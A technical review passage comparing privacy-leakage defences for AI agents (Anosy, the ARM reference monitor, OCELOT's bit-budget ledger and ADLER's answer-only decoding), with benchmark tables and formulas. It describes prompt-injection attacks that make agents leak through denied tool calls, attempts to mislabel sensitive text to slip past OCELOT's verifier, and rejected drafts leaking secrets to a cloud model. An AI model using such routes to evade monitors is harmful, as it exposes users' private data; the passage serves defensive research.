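For example, a restaurant chain's app asks whether a user is within 100 units of a branch, measured along a grid. A "yes" leaves 20,201 possible locations in a diamond shape, of which Anosy's box covers 6,837. If the app then asks about a branch 200 units further east, a second "yes" would leave only the point halfway between the branches. Anosy's boxes for the two branches don't overlap, so it counts zero locations and refuses the second query.

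Guria and colleagues tested Anosy on five questions from earlier work by Mardziel and colleagues. The table gives the results with up to three boxes per answer.

| Question | Part of the "yes" set missed | Part of the "no" set missed | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the user's birthday within a week? | None | None | 1.1 seconds |
| Might the user want a wedding photographer? | None | Under 1% | 1.1 seconds |
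| Might the user be interested in travel? | 67% | Under 1% | 13 seconds |
| Can a ship help an island? | 33% | 33% | 14 seconds |
| Might the user want a local pizza offer? | Over 99% | Over 99% | 55 seconds |

Several boxes work better than one for the birthday question. With a single box, Anosy missed 27% of the "no" set, because one box can cover the days before the excluded week or the days after it, but not both. The pizza question includes latitude and longitude in very fine steps, and the solver reached its time limit before finding good ranges. On average, this preparation took 54 times as long as one run of Mardziel's tool, but the program can reuse the result every time it runs.

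In a second experiment, Guria and colleagues placed 20 simulated users at random on a 400 × 400 grid. The restaurant chain could ask about up to 50 branches, but the answers had to leave more than 100 possible locations for each user. With one box per answer, Anosy answered the first three questions for every user but the sixth for only two. It answered at most seven questions for any user, or 14 with ten boxes per answer. Each run ended at the first refusal, so these figures don't show how many questions Anosy could have answered had it continued.

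Anosy's policy also counts possible values without considering how likely each one is. A hundred possible locations offer little protection if one of them is the user's home and the recipient knows that address.

### What a denied tool call can reveal

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a version of the refusal problem in AI agents. Injected text leads an agent to request a protected record, and a monitor denies the request. If the monitor words denials differently for protected and missing records, the agent's context now reveals that the record exists. A later message can pass that fact to an outsider. The denied call returned no data, so an ordinary information-flow system has nothing to label and allows the message. By repeating such requests, an attacker can gradually learn which resources exist and which ones the system protects.

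Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of tool calls and the data that passed between them. It records each denial in the graph and links it to the agent's next tool call. ARM then blocks any call it can trace back to a denial through such a link. The decisions follow fixed rules and don't involve a language model.

Chinaei compared ARM with a simple monitor that only checks whether a value has appeared earlier in the session. ARM blocked all three hand-written attacks and the simple monitor missed them all, but only one of the attacks involved a denial. The checks took less than a millisecond. Chinaei did not run a language model in these tests or measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls.

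ARM could often raise false alarms because it infers influence from timing. It treats the call after a denial as suspect even if the call is unrelated, and it can miss a leak that happens several steps later. The published algorithm also records the blocked call as a new denial. If implemented as written, it would then link and block the next call too, so one denial could stop the rest of the session.

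Bob's monitor prevents the leak by making refusals independent of the secret, whereas ARM tries to contain the information afterwards. The first approach would cover Chinaei's own denial scenario, in which ARM refuses to read a file because its path matches a protected pattern. ARM refuses before the request reaches the file system, so the agent would receive the same refusal if the file didn't exist. The refusal therefore reveals the rule but nothing about the file. Agent developers could apply this more widely by basing denials on information the requester already has and returning the same message each time.

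Some denials depend on secrets, as in the CaMeL example, where an attacker could learn a secret bit by bit from whether the policy blocked a run. User confirmation can have the same weakness. If Alex releases good sales figures and withholds bad ones, Marco can learn something about the figures from a refusal. Asking Alex to decide before seeing the figures would make the decision independent of their content, but Alex would then be approving a message without having read it.

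### From formal questions to an agent's messages

The birthday monitor's guarantee depends on an accurate model of what the advertiser initially believes. Suppose the advertiser has already narrowed Bob's birthday to days 264 to 273. A "yes" to the first question would then leave three possible days and a 33% chance of guessing correctly, rather than the 14.3% the monitor calculated. The cap based on the number of possible outputs avoids this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the advertiser's final chance of guessing correctly will stay below 20%.

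A monitor can allow for some uncertainty about what the recipient already believes by checking a set of possible starting beliefs and answering only if all of them stay within the threshold. Mardziel and colleagues, in their slides *Knowledge-based Security Policies*, give the example of a recipient who believes the user is between 30 and 60 years old and considers no age more than twice as likely as another. Under that assumption, the recipient starts with at most a 6.25% chance of guessing the age. An agent's designer would still have to justify a similar assumption for every website and person the agent contacts.

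Recipients can also pool their answers. If one advertiser asks about days 260 to 266 and another about days 261 to 267, a system that keeps a separate model for each advertiser would allow both questions. Mardziel suggests keeping a shared model alongside the individual ones and refusing a question if any of them exceeds the threshold.

Mardziel found that changing a secret more often can increase leakage if the changes follow a pattern an observer can learn.

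An agent's free text is harder to fit into this framework than an uncertain starting belief. The birthday monitor can compute what the program would return for every possible birthday. To apply the same rule to an email, trusted code would need to calculate how likely the model was to write that email, and every alternative email, under each possible value of the secret. This might be feasible for 365 birthdays and a short list of replies, but not when the secret is the contents of a mailbox and the reply can be any paragraph.

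Anosy has stricter limits. Its questions must use simple arithmetic on whole numbers, and its secrets can't be text. Guria and colleagues say it could handle questions with more than two answers by computing one set for each answer. They consider it possible to analyse new questions while the program runs, but this would take a lot of computation. Anosy would therefore suit an agent that answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether a customer is over 18 or lives in the delivery area.

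Even a fixed list can leak extra information if the model has read the secret. In the birthday case, the advertiser chooses the question without knowing Bob's birthday. A model that has read the birthday and can choose which of 16 questions to answer could encode up to 4 bits in that choice, even if every answer is harmless. Trusted code can prevent this by making the model choose before it reads the secret, or it can count the choice as part of the release. OCELOT allows more flexible messages but relies on estimates of what the recipient would believe after reading them.

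## OCELOT: a budget in bits for a whole task

OCELOT is a program that checks every message an agent sends during a task and counts the private data in it against a single budget, measured in bits. Xie and Li (2026) designed it for agents that write ordinary messages to many recipients, which the birthday monitor and Anosy can't handle. For each message, trusted code looks up how many bits to deduct instead of calculating what the recipient would believe after reading it. Xie and Li estimated these amounts in advance by having language models try to guess the secrets.

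An agent that books a flight may contact a search site, an airline and a payment processor, and it also sends text to the cloud model that plans its actions. The airline needs the passenger's date of birth to issue a ticket, but the search site doesn't. The recipients might also combine what they receive. OCELOT therefore has rules about which recipient needs which data, and it keeps a running total of the data disclosed to all of them.

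The program runs on the user's machine, inside the software that reads files, calls tools and exchanges text with the cloud model. The cloud model can only propose actions, and the design treats it as untrusted.

### From a draft message to a ledger entry

OCELOT has two parts. The defender is a small language model that reads each outgoing message and suggests how to make it less revealing. The verifier is deterministic code that decides whether the message may go out. Xie and Li trained the defender for this job but don't trust its output, because text planted in a message could mislead it too.

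Both parts use a rubric, a signed set of rules for one kind of task. It lists the secret fields, the recipients that need them, how many bits each disclosure uses and the total budget. The verifier chooses the rubric from trusted information, such as the tool's description and the recipient's identity, so an attacker can't get a more lenient one by rewording a request. If several rubrics match, the verifier applies the highest bit counts and the smallest budget, and allows only the operations that all of them permit. If none matches, the agent may only redact or drop sensitive text.

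The defender can propose five operations. The examples show what each might do to a date of birth.

| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Sends the text unchanged | 3 May 1985 |
| Generalize | Replaces it with a coarser value | 1985 |
| Substitute | Replaces it with a fixed template that contains nothing secret | "date of birth on file" |
| Redact | Replaces it with a marker | [REDACTED] |
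| Drop | Removes it | (nothing) |

A message then goes through the following steps:

1. The defender marks each sensitive passage. It names the secret field involved, states whether the recipient needs it and proposes an operation.
2. The verifier adds any secret fields that the tool's schema (its formal list of inputs) shows are present but the defender left out. It assigns the highest risk to these and to any passage with a malformed label. Unless a trusted rule establishes that the recipient needs them, the agent can only redact or drop them.
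3. The verifier applies the operations to the original message and confirms that the result matches the defender's proposal.
4. The verifier checks the labels. Every match for a known pattern, such as a date format, must lie in a marked passage. Passages that directly state unneeded data can't go out in full, and the edited message must still serve the task. The defender also answers random questions about its labels in a separate pass, and its answers must agree with them.
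5. The verifier calculates the charge.
6. A statistical audit makes a separate estimate of the leakage from the edited message. The verifier rejects the message if this estimate exceeds the charge by more than a set margin.
7. If the new total fits the budget, the verifier signs a ledger entry and then lets the message go. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later tampering is detectable.

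The charge in step 5 is

charge = μ · Σᵢ max over f of C(oᵢ, f)

where C(oᵢ, f) is the price of applying operation oᵢ to field f, and μ is a weight for the recipient. The weight is 1 for a service the task requires, 2 for a recipient that follows the rules but may keep records, and 4 for one that an attacker may control. OCELOT puts recipients it can't verify in the last group. The weights reflect policy, since an attacker learns no more from a date than an airline does.

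The verifier deducts from the budget the largest number of bits assigned to any field that a passage might contain, so the defender can't reduce the deduction by labelling a date of birth as a phone number. Free text could contain any secret field in the rubric, so the verifier deducts the largest number of bits assigned to any of them unless a trusted rule shows that the text is harmless.

The verifier can count a passage against the budget only if the defender marks it or a pattern matches it. "She can't fly on Tuesdays because of her infusions" suggests a diagnosis without stating one, and if both miss the hint, the sentence goes out without using any of the budget. Xie and Li tested attacks designed to hide or mislabel sensitive passages, and 1.7% succeeded on their main benchmark. That result is hard to reconcile with their claim that gaps in a rubric can make OCELOT too strict but never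 cause a leak.

### What happens when no version fits

When a release would exceed the budget, the verifier tries progressively less revealing operations, from keeping the text to dropping it, and repeats its checks each time. Some messages can't omit sensitive details. For example, an airline needs the passenger's full name and date of birth, so a ticket request without them fails the check that the message still serves the task. If no version passes, OCELOT refuses the release or refers it to the user.

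The number of bits deducted depends on the field, not its value, so a refusal for lack of budget reveals less than the refusals in the birthday example could. When too little budget remains, the verifier refuses to send any date of birth. The content checks don't guarantee the same treatment for every value, because their decisions can depend on what a message contains.

Xie and Li describe the channel to the user as audited but unbudgeted. It carries confirmations and shows users their own data, and there is no reason to charge for showing Alex his own inbox. However, they don't specify whether the verifier charges the budget when a user approves a release to an outside recipient. If it charges for a release that exceeds the remaining budget, the total goes over the limit, which their main theorem rules out. If it doesn't charge, the ledger omits data that the recipient now has, and every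 later balance check starts from a total that is too low.

A designer could resolve this by treating the approval as a one-time increase in the budget and recording the release's full bit count. The user would then need to know that the request exceeds the limit. In the procedure described earlier, trusted code refuses such requests before they reach the user. OCELOT can instead ask the user about the releases its budget would otherwise block, so a careless approval does more damage.

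### Buying a flight with a budget of 4 bits

Xie and Li illustrate the ledger with a user who asks an agent to find a morning flight from San Francisco to Boston for under $400 and buy it with a saved card. The budget is 4 bits. Sending a full legal name uses 1.2 bits and a full date of birth uses 1.4 bits, figures that they call placeholders.

The agent first sends the request to the cloud model and then queries a search site. Neither message contains secret fields, so the total stays at zero. Next, the agent sends the name and date of birth to the airline, which has a weight of 1:

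1 × (1.2 + 1.4) = 2.6 bits

The total of 2.6 bits is below 4, so the verifier approves the purchase. Finally, the agent sends the card's payment token to the payment processor, the only type of recipient for which the rubric allows the full token. If the agent tried to send it elsewhere, the verifier would drop the token, the payment would fail, and the request would go to the user. Xie and Li don't say how many bits the token would use, but it would have to fit into the remaining 1.4.

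The recipient's weight strongly affects how much of the budget a disclosure uses. The same name and date would use 5.2 bits if the agent sent them to the search site and 10.4 bits if an attacker might control the recipient, so the verifier would refuse both. Because an attacker-controlled recipient uses the budget four times as fast, it can receive at most 1 bit at the listed rates, which is enough to double its chance of guessing a secret.

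The flight example leaves out how the cloud model fills in the ticket request. In another illustration, Xie and Li class the cloud model's context as attacker-controlled and redact a date of birth before it gets there. The model then can't write the date into the request, so the local software would have to insert it afterwards.

### Why does a date of birth cost only 1.4 bits?

The price of an operation is meant to be an upper limit on

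log₂ ( maxₛ P̂(S = s | text) / maxₛ P(S = s) )

where S is the secret, P is the adversary's belief beforehand and P̂ is its belief after seeing the text. This is like min-entropy leakage, but for one particular message instead of an average over all possible messages.

By Xie and Li's own formula, a full date of birth leaks 15.2 bits if all 36,500 dates are equally likely, as in the earlier calculation. The placeholder is less than a tenth of this correct value, which is almost four times the 4-bit budget.

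If full disclosure leaks only 1.4 bits, the adversary must have had about a 38% chance of guessing the secret beforehand, because log₂(1/0.38) ≈ 1.4. This would make sense if the secret were a broad age group containing 38% of users. OCELOT's audit gives this reading some support because it handles at most 16 possible values for each variable, which is 4 bits if the values are equally likely.

Under this definition, the budget limits how well recipients can guess the age group but not the exact date. The agent sends the airline a full date, but the ledger records only 1.4 bits for the age group, even though a recipient could use the date to pass an identity check at a bank. A 4-bit budget also does not protect a single secret with 16 equally likely values.

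The airline might instead already have a 38% chance of guessing the date correctly, perhaps because a regular customer gave it for an earlier booking, but OCELOT assumes by default that all values are equally likely. The bit count could also refer to a different secret, such as a diagnosis that is easier to guess from a person's age. The budget would then limit guesses about the diagnosis but not the date. This fits the method less well, because the models that set the bit counts are used to guess the value of the field itself.

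Charging the full 15.2 bits would avoid these problems, but every flight booking would then need a budget of more than 15 bits, shared between the airline and all other recipients. The agent could use that budget to give the search site a year of birth, which is worth 6.6 bits, or 13.3 with the site's weight of 2. Only the rubric's rules about who needs the date would then prevent that disclosure. A designer could keep the total small by giving the airline a separate allowance for the data it must have.

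The actual amounts in bits may be more realistic than the placeholders. But to interpret any total, a reader needs to know the possible values of each secret and the probability assigned to each value.

### The theorem and the estimates

Xie and Li prove that the charges in the ledger never add up to more than the budget B:

Σ chargeᵢ ≤ B

The theorem holds because the total starts at zero, the verifier approves a release only if the new total is at most B, and a refusal leaves the total unchanged. Even an attacker who completely controls the defender can't push the recorded total over the limit, provided that the verifier and the software around it work correctly.

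It also doesn't ensure that the verifier deducts the right number of bits. A verifier that deducted zero for every message would satisfy it. The budget protects users only if the deductions are at least as large as what recipients actually learn, and Xie and Li treat whether they are as an empirical question.

OCELOT used experiments to set how many bits to deduct from the budget for each combination of an operation and a field. For each combination, it collected at least 500 examples and had two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3.5-27B, estimate the probability of each possible secret after reading the text. It used the result from whichever model gained more information and set the deduction high enough to cover about 95% of the examples. A disclosure that occurs in fewer than one message in twenty can therefore have little effect on the deduction, even if it reveals everything.

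Xie and Li then tested the budget deductions on new examples with two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives the share of releases in which the measured leakage didn't exceed the deduction.

| Operation | Stronger models | Models used to set prices |
|---|---|---|
| All operations together | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Generalize | 89.7% | 95.8% |
| Keep | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| Substitute | 97.6% | 99.1% |
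| Redact | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Drop | 100% | 100% |

The overall figures include passages that OCELOT removed or replaced, which reveal little to anyone. For text that still carries information, OCELOT counted too few bits about one time in ten against the stronger models. The shortfalls were small, averaging 0.06 bits, and most involved full payment tokens, full dates of birth and generalized diagnoses. Xie and Li later barred these three kinds of release to anyone except required services.

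Coverage rises to 95.3% with the audit and the safety margin, which averages 0.18 bits. In the published procedure, however, the margin only relaxes the test in step 6, and the ledger records the charge without it. Ten releases that each leak 0.18 bits more than their recorded charge would together leak 1.8 bits more than the ledger shows.

These percentages also apply to single releases. If each of n charges has a 5% chance of being too low, adding those chances guarantees only that all n are high enough with probability at least 1 − 0.05n. This lower bound is 50% for ten charges and 0% for twenty. Xie and Li acknowledge this bound and rely on the charges being conservative in practice.

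Charges for successive messages do add up correctly if the prices are right. Let M₀ be the adversary's best chance of a correct guess at the start and Mₙ its best chance after n messages. Then

log₂(Mₙ / M₀) = log₂(M₁ / M₀) + log₂(M₂ / M₁) + … + log₂(Mₙ / Mₙ₋₁)

The budget therefore has to count what each message reveals beyond the earlier ones. Xie and Li estimate this from sample sequences of messages. A real task can produce a sequence unlike any of the samples, and a real recipient may hold customer records that none of the test models had. The cap based on the number of possible outputs covers both cases, though it usually deducts more bits from the budget.

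### Results on 500 simulated tasks

The main benchmark has 500 synthetic tasks in 12 categories, such as booking travel and retrieving medical records. The tasks take 14.3 steps on average. Xie and Li ran every system five times and measured leakage with the two stronger models, which were given everything sent to recipients other than required services.

The OCELOT paper compared its system with CaMeL and with RTBAS, another information-flow defence for agents. It also tested a monitor that estimates leakage without limiting it, the same monitor with a ledger that blocks messages once the budget runs out, and a version of OCELOT with fixed rules in place of the trained defender.

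| System | Average leakage (bits) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 | 91.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 | 62.3% |
| OCELOT with a rule-based defender | 1.07 | 81.9% |
| RTBAS | 1.18 | 80.5% |
| Monitor with a ledger | 1.42 | 78.4% |
| Monitor alone | 2.84 | 89.8% |

OCELOT's leakage of 0.31 bits raises the chance of guessing a secret by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.43 for CaMeL and 2.27 for RTBAS. Its privacy advantage over CaMeL is modest, but its task completion rate is 29 percentage points higher. Xie and Li attribute the completion gap to CaMeL having to either release a field in full or deny it. OCELOT can send a year or a placeholder instead and continue the task. It also had the lowest leakage and the highest completion rate on the four other benchmarks they used.

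Adding a ledger to the monitor, which can only allow or block a message, halved its leakage but reduced completed tasks by 11 points. Compared with the monitor and ledger, the rule-based version of OCELOT, which can also make messages less detailed, reduced leakage by 0.35 bits and raised task completion by 3.5 points. Replacing the rules with the trained defender reduced leakage by another 0.76 bits and raised task completion by another 9.4 points. Xie and Li credit the operations on messages with most of OCELOT's advantage, but the trained defender seems to account for more of it.

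OCELOT's good performance thus depends on a model that recognizes sensitive passages accurately, although the limit on recorded charges doesn't.

To test long tasks, Xie and Li joined scenarios into sequences of up to 50 steps. OCELOT's leakage levelled off near 1 bit, and it completed 82.6% of the tasks. RTBAS's leakage passed 4 bits near step 45, and three systems that judged or monitored each message separately passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24. CaMeL's leakage stayed low, but it denied 58.3% of the tasks.

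In another test, several recipients pooled what they had received. Under OCELOT, the adversary's first guess at the secret was right 1.2% of the time with one recipient, 6.8% with four, and 11.9% with eight. With four recipients, the first guess was right 12.4% of the time under CaMeL and 33.6% under RTBAS. The shared budget slows this kind of attack, but the adversary still guessed right about ten times as often with eight recipients as with one.

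With message checking, tasks took 18.3% longer and used 1.4 times as many tokens. The median delay per release was about 0.2 seconds, most of it for the defender. OCELOT fell back to a refusal or a more restrictive treatment in 8.7% of cases. Xie and Li don't report how many requests went to users, so the results don't show how much of their attention the system requires.

### Tests beyond the rubrics

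The main benchmark favours OCELOT because Xie and Li generated its tasks from the same rubrics that determine how many bits each disclosure uses from the budget, what data the defender is trained on, and whether a message is still useful. They acknowledge this and report three further tests.

In the first two tests, OCELOT retrained the defender and recalculated the prices, first without one rubric and then without an entire category of tasks. Leakage was 0.39 bits on the omitted rubric and 0.52 bits on the omitted category. The results were worst for medical tasks, where text often implies a fact without stating it.

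The third test used 200 agent traces from human-written tasks with realistic personal details. Three annotators who had no part in the rubrics labelled the sensitive data by hand and judged whether each task succeeded. OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits, about twice as much as on the main benchmark, and completed 85.4% of the tasks. Attempts to hide or mislabel sensitive passages succeeded 4.1% of the time. The number of bits OCELOT assigned to a release was at least as high as the measured leakage in 89.4% of releases, or 95.1% with the margin and audit.

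This is the strongest evidence that OCELOT works outside its own rubrics. Its weakest point is the judgment of what a recipient needs, on which the annotators agreed least. For example, it is often debatable whether an airline needs a phone number.

### Why removing a check breaks the budget

Xie and Li also removed parts of OCELOT one at a time. The last column shows how often a task exceeded 4 bits.

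| Part removed | Average leakage (bits) | Tasks completed | Tasks over 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 91.3% | 0% |
| Second stage of the defender's training | 0.34 | 83.7% | 0% |
| Random questions about labels | 0.49 | 91.3% | 0% |
| Statistical audit | 0.58 | 91.4% | 0% |
| Fields added from tool schemas | 0.71 | 91.0% | 1.3% |
| Pattern checks | 0.94 | 90.8% | 2.1% |
| Highest-risk default for unlabelled text | 2.18 | 91.6% | 14.3% |

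The last three rows seem to contradict the theorem. None of those changes removes the balance check, so the recorded charges should still be within the budget.

The last column probably counts measured leakage, not recorded charges. Xie and Li report the same statistic for systems that have no ledger and therefore no charges to count. They also describe 4 bits as a common yardstick for all systems, which is different from the limit OCELOT enforces for each task. If OCELOT overlooks a diagnosis in an email, the ledger records no charge for it and stays under its limit, even though the adversary learns the diagnosis.

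On this reading, the zeros for the complete system are good experimental results. Xie and Li report no task over 4 bits in 22,585 runs (4,517 different test cases, five runs each). Contrary to their claim, these results don't confirm the theorem, because it would hold even if the adversary had learned every secret through unmarked text.

The checks cost almost nothing in completed tasks. Removing the highest-risk default increased leakage sevenfold and raised the completion rate by only 0.3 points.

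### How far the comparisons can be trusted

All the leakage figures exclude data sent to required services. In the flight example, the airline receives the passenger's full name and date of birth and the ledger records 2.6 bits, but the measured leakage would be zero. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how much data escapes beyond what the task requires, but it means that 0.31 bits isn't the total disclosed and that the collusion test doesn't cover an airline that shares its records with a search site.

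Xie and Li adapted the competing systems themselves. CaMeL and RTBAS have no equivalent of OCELOT's three recipient weights, so Xie and Li classed required services as trusted and everyone else as untrusted. This treats a search site that only keeps records the same as an attacker, which may explain some of CaMeL's refusals.

Two of the other comparisons have a more basic problem, because the systems don't match the works that Xie and Li cite for them. They attribute the leakage monitor to AgentDAM and also use a benchmark of that name with 1,142 scenarios. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 246 web tasks in which a language model judges whether an agent disclosed irrelevant private data. It doesn't estimate an adversary's beliefs in bits. Xie and Li also present FlexGuard as a filter that judges whether each disclosure suits its context. *FlexGuard*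 (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderator that scores text from 0 to 100 for harms such as violence and hate, with personal data as one of its categories.

Xie and Li may have built their own systems on these ideas, but their results for "AgentDAM" and "FlexGuard" can't count as results for the published versions. The same problem affects the monitor with a ledger, which was supposed to show how much a budget achieves by itself. It doesn't affect the comparison between the complete and rule-based versions of OCELOT.

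OCELOT appears to have no independent replication and no public copy of its code or main benchmark, although Xie and Li list the benchmark among their releases. The closest outside evidence comes from Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), who discuss OCELOT in *MNC* without rerunning it and test their own cumulative budget. Their system chooses the least risky message from a list written by the application's developer. It counts each message's increase in estimated risk against the budget, but doesn't measure that risk in bits.

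Xu and colleagues varied the budget, with 600 runs per setting. Increasing it from 0.1 to 1.0 raised the completion rate from 42.1% to 56.7%. The adversary's advantage, which is how much its accuracy improves when it sees the agents' internal messages, also rose from 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Increasing the budget to 2.0 added more leakage, raising the advantage to 6.2 points, without raising the completion rate.

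OCELOT's results are less clear on whether the ledger itself is worth the drop in completed tasks. Without a ledger, the system completed 56.7% of tasks with an advantage of 3.5 points. With a ledger at the recommended budget of 0.5, the advantage was the same and the system completed slightly fewer tasks, 54.8%. In the main comparison, the ledger reduced the advantage to 2.6 points, but the completion rate fell to 47.3%.

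Xu and colleagues also address what happens to data once an outside recipient has it, which OCELOT's budget doesn't control. Their system attaches rules to each message about who may forward it, whether agents may store it and when it expires. In a test where all versions sent the same text, a version that only rewrote messages allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, and the version with attached rules allowed 0.4%. Those rules work only where the system's own code handles the message, so they can't stop an airline from sharing a passenger's date of birth.

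## ADLER: a budget on what an answer tells a cloud model

OCELOT checks finished messages before they leave the user's machine. Some assistants have no finished message to check, because a small model on the user's device and a stronger model in the cloud write the answer together, token by token. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADLER for this arrangement. The local model reads the private document, while the cloud model receives only a public view, which is text the user has agreed to send, such as the question without the document. ADLER ensures that, besides the public view, the client (the software on the user's device) sends the cloud only the answer. It also limits how much the answer can reveal, using a budget in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

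Developers combine a small model with a larger one because small models reason poorly. In *SpecSteer*, Lv, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared small models that had access to a person's past writing with larger models that did not. On writing tasks, the larger models did better on 22 of 24 measures.

### How rejected drafts leak a secret

SpecSteer combines the models through speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up large models. A small model predicts the next few tokens, called a draft. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. Normally both models receive the same text, but in SpecSteer only the small one receives the user's history. Lv and colleagues argue that this protects privacy because the history stays on the device. *AsymSpec* (2026) describes a similar split, mainly to save computation, in which the small model receives the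 full input and the large one receives a compressed version.

However, the drafts leave the device. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks whether they can transfer $5,000. The local model has read the bank statement and drafts a reply that mentions the $12,480 balance. Apart from this draft, the cloud model has only the question, so it rejects the draft and writes that the answer depends on the balance. The final answer contains nothing private, but the cloud model has received the balance.

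In the worst case, the local model always drafts a token that encodes the secret and the cloud model always rejects it. The answer is then the same for every secret, so someone who checked only the answers would never find out that the cloud had received the whole secret. Redacting the prompt doesn't prevent this leak, because the local model writes its drafts from the original document.

To see whether this happens in practice, Yuan and colleagues inserted a random six-digit code into each of 96 documents and asked for the code in half of them. With private drafts, no answer contained the code, but in 5 of these 48 sessions, rejected drafts exposed all six digits to the cloud. This count is a lower bound because it excludes sessions that exposed only some of the digits. In the other 48 sessions, which asked about something else, the full code never reached the cloud. The test used plain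 speculative decoding. SpecSteer also sends every draft, but it has its own rules for accepting and correcting them, so its leak rate could differ.

Other designs upload the local model's probabilities or return only the tokens of the answer. Zhang, Zou and colleagues compared the two on medical questions in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026). They marked the private words needed to answer each question and counted how many appeared among the 100 most likely tokens at any step. The share was 56.6% when the device uploaded probabilities and 43.0%, measured in the cloud model's own predictions, when it sent only answer tokens. The 43.0% figure probably overstates the leak, because a model can predict some medical terms from the question alone.

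Their defence, CoVeil, reduced the first figure by about three quarters with almost no loss of accuracy, but it reduced the second only to 40.4%. It also gives no formal limit on what the cloud can learn.

### Sending only the answer

ADLER produces an answer as follows:

1. The client sends the approved view to the cloud.
2. The cloud model writes its most likely continuation, up to eight tokens at a time. With each token, it returns the probabilities of its 64 top candidates.
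3. The client adjusts these probabilities using the local model's reading of the document and draws each token of the answer itself.
4. At the first token that differs from the cloud's, or after eight tokens, the client sends the answer so far. The cloud model continues from there.

In the bank example, the cloud model might begin with "It" while the client draws "Yes". The client then sends only "Yes". The cloud never receives a draft, a local probability or a rejected token.

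Let X be the private document, V the approved view, Y the answer and R the cloud's own random choices. The transcript T is everything the cloud observes. Yuan and colleagues prove that V, R and Y completely determine T, and therefore

I(X; T | V, R, Y) = 0

Someone who already has the view and the answer learns nothing more about the document from the messages. This follows because each message is the beginning of the answer, and the cloud's replies determine where the message ends. The result holds even if the cloud returns false probabilities to extract information. To check the software, Yuan and colleagues reconstructed the client's messages in 57,372 sessions from the view, the answer and the cloud's replies, and every reconstruction matched.

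Working in blocks of eight tokens also saves time. ADLER needs 52 requests for a typical maths answer, while a system that exchanges one token per request needs 292. Yuan and colleagues estimate that having fewer requests cuts communication time from 29.6 to 5.4 seconds on a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip. Software for running open models offers the features ADLER requires, but commercial cloud services currently offer only some of them.

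### Charging for private evidence

The answer can still reveal private data, so the ledger charges for the document's influence on it. The client first builds a public reference, p̃, from the cloud's reply alone. It consists of the cloud's probabilities for its top candidates, with a small remainder spread over all other tokens. The client then shifts this distribution towards the private evidence:

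μ(x) ∝ p̃(x) · e^(λ · s(x))

The score s(x) measures how strongly the local model's reading of the document supports token x. For maths problems, it depends on how much more likely the local model finds x when it can read the private numbers. The weight λ runs from 0 (no private evidence) to 1. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the shifted distribution and the reference:

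charge = Σₓ μ(x) · ln( μ(x) / p̃(x) )

Suppose the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 20% and "It" 80%, and the bank statement reverses these figures. Using the reversed probabilities would use 0.8 · ln 4 + 0.2 · ln ¼ = 0.83 nats of the budget, whichever word the client then draws. If only 0.3 nats remain, the client reduces λ until "Yes" has a probability of about 55%. Once the budget is used up, λ stays at 0, and the rest of the answer comes from the public reference.

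The ledger is therefore a privacy filter of the kind described earlier. For stricter divergences, it builds on a filter from *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020). The document can affect when the budget runs out, as it could affect refusals in the birthday example. This leaks nothing more, because the cloud can observe the cutoff only through the answer, and the charges already limit how much the whole answer depends on the document.

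The accounting depends on the cloud model proposing its most likely token. If it instead proposed a random token for the client to accept or reject, a client with no private evidence would accept every proposal, so a single rejection would prove that private evidence had played a part. Because a rejection has zero probability under the reference, the divergence would be infinite, even if the token itself used little of the budget.

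### Choosing a budget for a six-digit code

If the charges never exceed a budget of β nats, three limits follow:

- I(X; T | V) ≤ β. The cloud's observations contain at most β nats of information about the document, on average.
- TV ≤ √(2β). TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference that switching between two documents with the same view can make to the probability of any observation.
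- kl(r ‖ 1/m) ≤ β. Here r is the cloud's chance of guessing a secret with m equally likely values.

The second limit says nothing for budgets of 0.5 nats or more, because a difference in probability can't exceed 1. The third is the most useful for choosing a budget. Its left side is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes:

kl(r ‖ q) = r · ln(r/q) + (1 − r) · ln( (1 − r)/(1 − q) )

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so q is one in a million. With r = 0.336, the formula gives

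0.336 · ln(336,000) + 0.664 · ln(0.664) ≈ 4.0

A budget of 4 nats therefore limits the chance of a correct guess to about 0.34. To limit it to 0.001, the budget must be

0.001 · ln(1,000) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.006 nats

This leaves almost no room for the document to affect the answer.

The 4-nat guarantee is weaker than it seems. Four nats are 5.8 bits, and a 5.8-bit cap based on the number of possible outputs would let the chance of guessing the code grow at most 55-fold, to 55 in a million. But the guarantee limits KL divergence, which is an average and has the same weakness as Shannon mutual information. An assistant can reveal the entire code in a third of its answers and nothing in the rest, and still stay within 4 nats.

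The ledger can instead charge by Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σₓ p̃(x) · ( μ(x)/p̃(x) )^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. Higher values of α give more weight to tokens that the private evidence makes much more likely. The table shows the largest budgets the theorem permits for the six-digit code.

| Acceptable chance of a correct guess | Budget with KL charges | Budget with Rényi charges (α = 2) |
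|---|---|---|
| 34% | 4 nats | 11.7 nats |
| 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 1% | 0.08 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.006 nats | 0.7 nats |

The budgets in the last column allow less than they seem to, because the same token uses more of the budget. The "Yes" in the bank example would use 1.18 nats instead of 0.83. Yuan and colleagues used only KL charges in their experiments, so it is unclear how much the stricter charges would reduce accuracy.

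The limits on guessing assume that every value is equally likely given the approved view, which is false if the cloud's operator already has part of the code from another source.

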